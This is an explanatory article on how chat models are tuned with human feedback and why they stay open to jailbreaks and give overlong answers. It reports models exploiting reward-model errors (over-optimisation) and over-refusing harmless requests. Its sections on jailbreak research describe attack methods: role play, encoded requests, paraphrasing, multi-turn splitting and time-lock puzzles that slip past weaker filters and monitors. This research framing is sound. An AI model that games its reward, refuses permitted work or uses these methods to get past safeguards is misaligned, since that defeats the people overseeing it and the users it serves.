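# Jailbreaks and Overlong Answers: Two Known Limitations of Chat Models Tuned on Human Preferences

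## How chat models are tuned on human preferences, and the faults named at ChatGPT's launch (2020–2022)

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A network with only this training continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, and it has no particular tendency to refuse requests for dangerous help. Developers of chat models therefore add a second round of training, in which people write example answers and then judge the model's answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

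Chat models tuned on human preferences have had two known faults since they were first released to the public. Users can get past their safeguards with a suitably worded prompt, a technique known as a jailbreak. The models also often give longer answers than the question needs, a fault called verbosity. OpenAI (2022) acknowledged both in the post that introduced ChatGPT, saying that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions and was often too wordy. The training procedure helps explain both faults, because the same set of human judgments teaches the model to be useful and to refuse, and unintentionally teaches it how long its answers should be.

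### The three stages

ChatGPT's training procedure comes from two earlier OpenAI projects. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to almost any kind of instruction and called the models InstructGPT. ChatGPT used the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight changes in how OpenAI collected the data.

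The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model is trained to reproduce them. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors did this work, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts, many of them from customers of OpenAI's earlier models. For ChatGPT, trainers wrote whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. The resulting supervised fine-tuned model is already a usable assistant. But as Stiennon and colleagues pointed out, this kind of training does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym.

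In the second stage, contractors compared answers instead of writing them. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and the team collected rankings for 33,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model on the pairs. This is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

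A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects those numbers to human choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of answers A and B, $e$ is the constant 2.718…, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a person prefers A to B. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the whole scale to make the human-written examples average zero.

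Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Formally, it minimises this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here, $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that won a comparison, and $y_l$ is the one that lost. $D$ is the collection of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley–Terry curve again. A ranking of $K$ answers produces $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs.

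In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, a reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would, but was still wrong on more than a quarter of pairs. The contractors who labelled the data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When the labellers were split into groups, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had been trained on 72% of the time, and those of labellers outside the training data 70% of the time. A reward model is also not given the reasons for a choice. It combines accuracy, tone, safety and length into one number, so any feature that tends to accompany winning answers can raise the score, whether or not it made them win.

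The third stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The chat model in training is called the policy, because mathematically it is a probability distribution over answers. It starts as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model, writes an answer to a prompt, receives the reward model's score, and adjusts so that high-scoring answers become likelier. No person takes part in this loop. InstructGPT went through it 256,000 times on about 31,000 prompts, using an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The quantity that training maximises is

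$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(z)\big]$$

where $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the supervised fine-tuned model gives the same answer. The last term, weighted by $\gamma$, mixes in ordinary text $z$ from the original training data $D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}$, since RLHF alone had made the model worse on some standard language tests.

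The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm in it equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. Stiennon and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$ for the larger of their two final summarisers, which ended at a KL divergence of 14 from its starting point. The penalty therefore lowered its reward by 0.7 points on average. An answer that scores 0.7 points higher than another has about a 67% predicted chance of being preferred. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the term keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

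This tuning made models much more useful. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

### Over-optimisation

The weak point is that the policy is trained to maximise a reward model's prediction of what people like. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an early reward model, to varying degrees, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model predicted further gains, but labellers rated the summaries worse, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that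 a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Collecting enough human labels to map the effect would have been very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they used to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score throughout. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

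The curves had a simple shape. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, a measure of how far training has gone. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

with $a$ and $b$ constants fitted to the data. Roughly, $a$ is how fast quality improves at first and $b$ is how fast the errors of the learned score catch up. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and from there on every further step makes the answers worse by the gold standard. Gao and colleagues also tested a method without any training, best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. There the law was $R(d) = d\,(a - bd)$, with its peak at $d = a/2b$. They had settled on that formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, so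 it is more than a curve drawn through points after the fact.

Larger reward models reached higher peak gold scores, and more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Larger policies did not over-optimise more. Ouyang and colleagues had included a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation, but in Gao and colleagues' set-up it worked like stopping the training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it holds, the penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward model only by keeping the policy close to the starting model.

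In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the measured curves of true quality turn downward as the policy is optimized for higher learned scores. Well-behaved random error in the score would not explain this. They proved that with such error, choosing high scores would still raise true quality, though more slowly than the score, because some high scores would be due to luck. Either the noise is not well-behaved or the policy is finding answers that the reward model systematically misjudges. The experiment does not identify those answers. It also does not show how closely its gold standard, a neural network whose judgments are always consistent, resembles a crowd of people who agree three times in four.

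The basic curve has held up. Many developers later dropped the separate reward model and trained the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits those methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem in those methods and may have made it worse. Gao and colleagues never found an equally clean law for the amount of preference data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still listed this gap in September 2026.

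### Teaching a model to refuse

Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when judging training data for InstructGPT. The resulting models followed instructions in most cases, even when doing so could lead to harm, and the team called this perhaps their greatest limitation. When a prompt asked for maximally biased text, InstructGPT produced more toxic output than GPT-3 of the same size. The team left refusals to later work and warned that a model trained to refuse might over-generalise and turn down innocuous requests, a failure now called over-refusal.

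Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For one, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. For the other, they did red-teaming, which means trying to make the system fail. They tried to draw out harmful replies and marked the more *harmful* of the two. The researchers let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time. They then used both sets to train the same reward model and policy. A model trained this way learns to refuse without a programmed rule, because refusals earn high scores on certain prompts.

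The two goals conflicted, and Bai and colleagues measured by how much. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did significantly worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness data did significantly worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply. A reward model that had learned nothing about harm would be right half the time, so the one trained on helpfulness data must have learned something that usually led it to pick the more harmful reply, presumably that the reply that complies is better.

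Training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data eased the conflict, especially in larger models. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in their largest (52 billion). Policies trained on the mixture were very helpful and much harder to red-team than those trained only on helpfulness data. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) repeated this finding as the starting point for its own method.

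At an earlier stage of the project, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, for instance recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to over-optimisation for harmlessness. The policy's harmlessness scores had climbed to the extreme top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary part. The researchers thought this happened because a model need only recognise a red-teaming request as harmful and decline in a sentence to score well, which is much easier to learn than being helpful.

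The researchers' own data made the problem worse because workers always continued the conversation from the more harmful reply. After the first turn, the data therefore never showed the model what a really good response to a harmful request might look like. The researchers had hoped the model would act something like a hostage negotiator, able to explain its objection and persuade the person to change their mind. They partly fixed the problem by including more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning.

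OpenAI has described ChatGPT's safety tuning (the part of training that teaches refusals) in less detail, but the outline is similar. According to OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), human reviewers rated possible outputs for various example prompts under written guidelines, which included a rule against completing requests for illegal content. The model then generalised from those ratings to whatever users typed. In *‘I can’t answer that’*, Kopytoff (2023) reported that the guidelines dated from July 2022 and listed content promoting hate or glorifying violence among the things to decline, and that OpenAI updated them in December with lessons from the launch. By February 2023, OpenAI had conceded that ChatGPT refused some things it shouldn't and failed to refuse some things it should.

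Such guidance has since grown into a public rulebook, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented it in May 2024 as guidelines for the people who carry out RLHF. It touched on both faults, with rules on harm and a default to be thorough but efficient. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) stated in October 2025 that the company's production models did not yet fully reflect it.

### The first signs of lengthening

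The tendency to run long appeared in the first of these projects, even though the task was to write short summaries. Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, and they listed concision among the qualities of a good summary in their instructions to labellers, though near the bottom. The models still learned to write longer summaries. On news articles, the larger model's summaries averaged 175 characters after human feedback, compared with 127 for the supervised model of the same size.

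To check how much of the models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicted each human choice from which system had written each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. With that logarithm set to zero, the regression estimates how often one system would beat another at equal length. People had preferred the larger human-feedback model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time. Controlling for length lowered that figure to about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of the advantage over the supervised model.

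So about a third of the gain came from length, and most of it did not. Some of that third may still reflect better summaries, because a longer summary can cover more of the post, and coverage closely tracked the labellers' overall ratings. The regression does not separate this useful length from padding. These models were also limited to 48 tokens, whereas InstructGPT could write up to about 1,000.

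A second test examined the reward model directly. Labellers edited summaries to improve them, and other people judged whether the edited version was better. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. (A table in the paper's appendix gives 76.2% for people and 66.0% for the reward model.) When the edit made the summary longer, the appendix shows almost no difference, 89.2% against 88.6%. The reward model therefore undervalued improvements that shortened a summary. This is length bias, a grader's tendency to score an answer by its length as well as its quality. Training a policy against such a grader rewards the policy for adding words.

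Ouyang and colleagues noted a related fault in InstructGPT, which could give long, hedging answers to simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved before saying that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The team had told labellers to reward epistemic humility. They suspected that labellers may have rewarded hedging as a result, and that the reward model learned this preference. The instructions for the final evaluations did tell labellers that a helpful answer is not overly long or rambling.

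### The launch list

ChatGPT's launch post listed five limitations. The model sometimes wrote plausible but wrong or nonsensical answers. It was sensitive to small changes in the wording of a prompt. It was often excessively verbose and overused phrases such as reminders that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. It usually guessed at the meaning of an ambiguous question when it should have asked. It sometimes responded to harmful instructions or showed bias, despite efforts to make it refuse. OpenAI had added a separate filter, the Moderation API, to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content, but expected it to miss some of that content and flag some safe content by mistake.

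The post attributed verbosity to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive and to "well-known over-optimization issues", for which OpenAI cited Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues. The summarisation work directly supports the first cause, at least for summaries. The second is more of an inference, because Gao and colleagues varied the size of models and datasets and tracked scores but did not study answer length. Their result makes it likely that a policy will exploit whatever its reward model gets wrong, and Stiennon and colleagues had shown that a reward model gets length wrong. Combining the two findings is reasonable, but OpenAI published no measurement of how much each cause contributed in ChatGPT itself, and researchers took up that question in earnest only in 2023.

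The list also separates sensitivity to phrasing from harmful answers. As OpenAI describes it, one wording of a question may produce a reply that the answer is unknown, while a slight rephrasing produces the correct answer. Even the same prompt can produce different answers, because each is sampled from the policy, which is a probability distribution. This is an everyday problem for users who want nothing improper and don't know which wording will work. Harmful answers don't always involve a trick either, since a model may comply with a plain request. When OpenAI invited feedback at launch, it was particularly interested in harmful outputs that could arise in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions".

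A jailbreak deliberately exploits the same sensitivity to wording. The person knows what the model ought to refuse and looks for a wording that it won't refuse. If a refusal fails on one wording in a hundred, someone who asks once will almost certainly be refused, but someone who tries a hundred unrelated wordings has a 63% chance of getting past the refusal at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and people who jailbreak models share what works, so the true chance of success may be much higher. A refusal rate measured on ordinary requests is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will resist someone determined to get past its refusals.

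## Why safety-tuned models could be talked out of refusing (2023)

Jailbreaks for ChatGPT spread on social media from its first weeks. Developers trained their models against the ones they saw, but new ones kept working. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that jailbreaks kept working because safety tuning has two built-in weaknesses, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization. They tested the idea by using it to build their own jailbreaks.

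### Two explanations

A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives compete when a prompt makes them incompatible. Suppose a prompt pairs a harmful request with a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the answer, and refusing would break that instruction. Training penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it may begin to comply. Ordinary text rarely moves from a willing opening to an abrupt refusal, so the model then tends to continue into the harmful part.

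Wei and colleagues traced this conflict to the training objective. InstructGPT's objective included the KL penalty and a term for predicting ordinary text, so the policy always had to balance safety against other goals. The KL penalty supports this argument less well than the text-prediction term, because it keeps the policy close to the supervised fine-tuned model, which may already have learned some refusals from its example answers. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness-only reward model tended to score the more harmful reply higher, which is better evidence of a conflict.

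Mismatched generalization occurs when a model understands a request in a form that its safety tuning didn't cover, and so responds as it would to any other instruction. This can happen because pretraining, the first round of training on raw text, includes many languages, computer encodings and odd formats, while safety tuning uses a much smaller and less varied set of prompts.

Both explanations concern training data and methods that OpenAI and Anthropic had not fully published. Wei and colleagues could only send prompts and read the answers, so their evidence is indirect. Researchers later began studying how refusal is represented inside a model.

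### Thirty prompting methods on three models

The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from OpenAI and Claude v1.3 from Anthropic, all announced in March and April 2023. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and Anthropic had described Claude v1.3 as less susceptible to attack.

The main test set held 32 harmful requests. Half came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and Wei and colleagues adapted the other half from an existing red-teaming dataset. The developers had therefore considered these requests harmful and used them to guide safety tuning. GPT-4 wrote a larger set of 317 requests. The researchers kept only requests that both GPT-4 and Claude refused, and they did not look at this set until they had collected the answers, so they could not have designed jailbreaks to fit it.

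The researchers compared 30 methods, including a control that sent the request unchanged. Some methods used instructions that make a refusal awkward. Others disguised the request, asked for an unusual format or set up a role play, and several combined these ideas. In a few cases, a language model helped disguise the request. The researchers read the answers themselves, including 2,970 for the main set, and labelled each as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear.

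The table gives the share of the 32 requests that drew an on-topic answer.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Encoded request | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Combinations of simple methods worked best. The most effective one got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests, and a slightly simpler version got Claude to answer 84%. Wei and colleagues tried only their top three methods on the 317 unseen requests. The best rates for a single method were 93% for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude, and at least one of the three methods worked on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

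Two controlled comparisons test the competing-objectives explanation. An instruction about the form of the answer got past GPT-4's refusals on seven of the 32 requests, while a neutral version did so on two. Instructions that ruled out the usual ways of refusing worked on eight requests, while the opposite instructions worked on none. Both results fit the explanation, but the counts are small. The first comparison is uninformative for Claude because neither version worked.

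The encoded requests are the clearest case of mismatched generalization. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read them, and 91% of its answers were unclear. The more capable GPT-4 could read them, which made it vulnerable to this attack, and it answered about a third. Role play, by contrast, worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4.

Claude's results suggest that training against known jailbreaks can make them much less effective. Anthropic had apparently trained the model to refuse harmful role play. Of four role-play prompts from a public jailbreak site, three never worked on Claude and the fourth worked on only three of the 32 requests. The training also seems to have made Claude refuse a harmless control question when it came inside one of these role plays. For each of the 32 requests, at least one other method still worked.

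These figures measure how often a prompt gets past a refusal. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality, and noted only anecdotally that the answers often appeared informative and accurate. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured quality on much newer models, using 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks. When jailbroken, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. Poor answers may have offered some protection in 2023, but that protection shrinks as models improve.

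### Ordinary rewording and longer conversations

Most of the prompts in *Jailbroken* look strange. If only strange prompts worked, a developer could train on more of them or block whatever looks unnatural. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) therefore tested ordinary questions in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* They took 100 harmful requests in ten categories and had a language model reword each about 1,000 times. Some rewordings were plain paraphrases. Others were questions derived from harmful answers, so they contained details of the subject. The instructions for writing them did not mention jailbreaking.

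A request counted as broken if one or more of its rewordings drew an unsafe answer on at least three of four tries. Plain paraphrases broke 41% of the requests on GPT-4 and 66% on GPT-3.5. The answer-derived questions broke 82% and 93%. On GPT-4, paraphrases broke 80% of the requests about malware and hacking but only 10% of those about physical harm. The answer-derived questions broke all requests in both categories.

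Whether GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, refused a request often depended on the wording. It refused all 100 requests in their original wording, and repeating each one a hundred times worked for only three. Paraphrasing worked for 67. Addepalli and colleagues suspected that the original requests, which are public, had been part of the model's training data. If so, the model had learned to refuse those wordings better than other wordings of the same requests.

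On average, only about 22 of the 1,000 paraphrases of a request worked on GPT-4o. If every paraphrase had an independent 2% chance of working, a thousand tries would break nearly every request, so the successes must have clustered on some requests and largely missed others. A casual user would make far fewer than a thousand tries, though a program could easily make that many. Questions derived from an answer can drift away from the original request, so the 82% partly reflects somewhat different questions. This is less of a problem for the paraphrases.

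Programs can also search for attack text that no person would write. In 2023, Zou and co-authors showed that attacks optimised this way against some models also worked on others.

Safety-tuning data also had a gap in its coverage of conversations. According to Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Speak Out of Turn*, the data came mostly from single exchanges or from conversations on one topic. They split each of 520 harmful requests into a few milder questions, which they put to the model one at a time before combining the answers in the last turn. When they split requests by hand, they used an average of 2.4 questions per request and at most four.

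GPT-4, acting as the judge, rated 39% of the resulting conversations with GPT-4 itself as harmful. The rates for the other models ranged from 23% for Claude 2 to 81% for Google's Gemini Pro. To test whether spreading the questions over several turns mattered, Zhou and colleagues also sent all the questions for a request in a single message. The rates then fell to 10% for GPT-4, 6% for Claude 2 and 22% for Gemini Pro.

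The comparison between one message and several is more convincing than the rates themselves. Llama Guard, a model built to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, flagged only 9% to 20% of the same hand-split conversations. Zhou and colleagues looked through some cases and sided with GPT-4, which they thought better at noticing harm spread over several turns. That is plausible, but they did not report a systematic comparison with human ratings. (How to choose a trustworthy grader is a large problem in its own right.)

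### Whether scale helps

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not by itself fix either weakness, because the objective contains the same conflict at every size and each new ability is one more thing for safety tuning to cover. The encoded requests support the claim about abilities, but the claim about the objective is less certain because Bai and colleagues had already found that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness data eased in larger models.

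Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested how size affected resistance to attack in two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. They mostly gave the models simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam, and used automated attacks to try to cause errors. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to attack. Size did not reliably help models without safety training, but the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had undergone safety training, resisted better as they grew.

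In the same experiments, Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers on successful attacks, a defence known as adversarial training, and then attacked them again. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker gained an advantage. This advantage shrank as the models got larger, so the defender might eventually have the advantage. Most of this evidence comes from classifiers such as spam filters, and it may not apply to chat models.

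Size is only a rough measure of capability, and studies of capability give more support to the idea that progress makes models harder to jailbreak. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safety tuning from 22 open models and had them try to jailbreak other models, in over 600 pairings. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. Attack success rates fell as the target's score on a general-knowledge benchmark rose, and they dropped sharply once the target outscored the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues forecast from this trend that human red-teamers will become less effective against future models.

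That is the best evidence against a strong reading of the claim in *Jailbroken*, but it has two weaknesses. First, more capable models were also better attackers, so people who attack using a current model may keep pace. Second, recent models may have had better safety tuning as well as greater capability. Four early models from Meta's Llama family resisted far better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety tuning.

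Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, differences in capability account for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks from a public competition ($R^2 = 0.097$). This result and Panfilov and colleagues' can both be right, because the competition's attackers were people, while many of Panfilov and colleagues' were small models much weaker than a strong target. AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) is consistent with that conclusion. Most leading models behaved well until the testers applied jailbreaks, and then some deteriorated steeply while Anthropic's Claude models barely changed.

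*Jailbroken* predates another kind of scaling, giving a model more time to reason before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). On tasks with clear rules, such as arithmetic in which an attacker tries to get a particular wrong answer, attack success rates usually fell towards zero as reasoning time grew, even though the models had no special training against these attacks.

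More reasoning had mixed results against harmful requests. Forty human red-teamers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to jailbreak o1-preview at its lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at its highest. More reasoning also helped against 35 known jailbreaks. But an automated attacker that could rephrase its requests succeeded within a few tries at every reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues blamed ambiguity in the task more than weakness in the model. If a reworded request omits the harmful purpose, the rules may allow an answer even if it would still be useful for that purpose. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but extra reasoning does not fix rules that allow such answers.

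Other researchers have since found limits to when reasoning helps. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that the benefit reverses if attackers can see the model's reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reported that extra reasoning adds most to models that are already robust. The evidence suggests that size, capability and reasoning time help a model apply the safety tuning it has but do not replace it.

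### A limit on reducing bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argued in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that safety tuning would not be enough even if a developer extended it to every kind of input and made harmful answers extremely rare. They proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out a behaviour that training has reduced but not removed.

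They give every sentence a score for a behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's score is the average over the sentences it would write. They then treat the model $P$ as a mixture of an ill-behaved source of text, $P_-$, and a well-behaved one, $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved source before anyone has typed anything. Safety tuning can make it tiny, but a prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt $s$ the odds that the text is coming from the ill-behaved source are

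$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

If the prompt is much more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, the fraction on the right is large and can offset a very small $\alpha$.

How long a prompt this takes depends on how different the two sources are. Wolf and colleagues assume that each new sentence from $P_-$ raises the logarithm of $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$ by more than some fixed amount $\beta$, on average. The odds then grow exponentially with the number of sentences. They also assume that the ill-behaved source has an average score of at most $\gamma$, a negative number, whatever prompt comes before. Then for any small $\epsilon > 0$, there is a prompt that pulls the whole model's score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

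$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Because $\alpha$ appears inside a logarithm, making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about $6.9/\beta$ sentences to the prompt needed. Wolf and colleagues estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20 for the Llama models they tested. Even at 18, the ill-behaved source starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, these ranges give prompts of roughly one to seven sentences.

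An experiment on Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, roughly matched the formula. Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable and fed the copy's sentences to the original, which began to behave the same way after about three sentences. They also found that $\beta$ was about five times larger in the RLHF-tuned model than in the same model before tuning. From this they conjectured that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

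The result also holds for some simple protections. If the developer places a fixed instruction to behave well before the user's text, the prompt length that guarantees a successful jailbreak grows in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text, so the user has to write more to outweigh them. If the system generates $n$ answers and returns the best-behaved one, the prompt needs only another $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences.

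The result depends heavily on its assumptions. One can write any model as a mixture of two sources, so that step adds no restriction. But the proof requires the ill-behaved source to stay bad after *every* prompt and to remain distinguishable from the other source however long the text becomes. A nonzero chance of one harmful sentence guarantees neither. A model that sometimes writes a harmful sentence and then corrects it might have no such source. The proof also assumes that every sentence has a correct score, and it covers only the next sentence the model writes. The experiments tested attitudes, such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, but help with a dangerous technical task also requires knowledge, and an answer can have a bad enough score and still be incorrect.

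The theorem also does not cover a system with outside safeguards. Choosing the best of $n$ answers differs from filtering because it always returns one of them, while a filter can return nothing. The prompts in the proof consist of text typical of the ill-behaved source, which a safeguard classifier might recognise. A provider can also cap prompt length or suspend an account after repeated attempts. Wolf and colleagues' formula gives no estimate of how hard such a system would be to jailbreak.

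### Must a safeguard be as capable as the model?

Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms, including those outside the model, should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. If OpenAI had screened GPT-4's prompts with a model that could not decode the encoded requests, that model could not have recognised them as harmful. They expected this problem to grow as models became able to hide content in subtler ways. GPT-4 had already helped to automate some of their jailbreaks.

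Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, gave the argument a mathematical form. Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. An attacker can lock a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks innocent. A model that runs long enough to solve the puzzle can follow the instruction, but a filter that runs significantly faster than the model cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. If time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally assume, such a filter cannot be relied on for every possible model.

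The theorem concerns every possible model, and Ball and colleagues constructed one that solves these puzzles and obeys what it finds. They conceded that its behaviour may be contrived, but argued that contrived flaws have turned into real ones before, citing a 2016 theft of over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The theorem does not establish that any deployed chat model has the flaw, nor does it rule out safeguards that can read the model's internal workings.

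The parity argument seems right about perfect protection but too pessimistic about useful protection. A weaker filter can block prompts it cannot read, though it will then refuse some harmless ones, and it can check the answer as well as the question. AISI warned that an attacker and a model might converse in an encoding that a weaker monitor does not understand, and its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. But some systems took much more effort to break than others. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. AISI credited such progress to extra layers of safeguards, including separate monitoring models, and to developers finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster.

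## Why preference training made answers longer (2023)

Unlike jailbreaks, which users have to seek out, overlong answers turn up in ordinary use. In its launch post, OpenAI attributed them to trainers' preference for longer answers and to over-optimisation, but measured neither cause. In 2023, two research groups measured how length affects RLHF, using open models and public preference data. Their results support the explanation that raters slightly prefer longer answers, the reward model learns to use length as a shortcut for predicting their choices, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy to write more because longer answers score higher.

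### Raters lean towards longer answers

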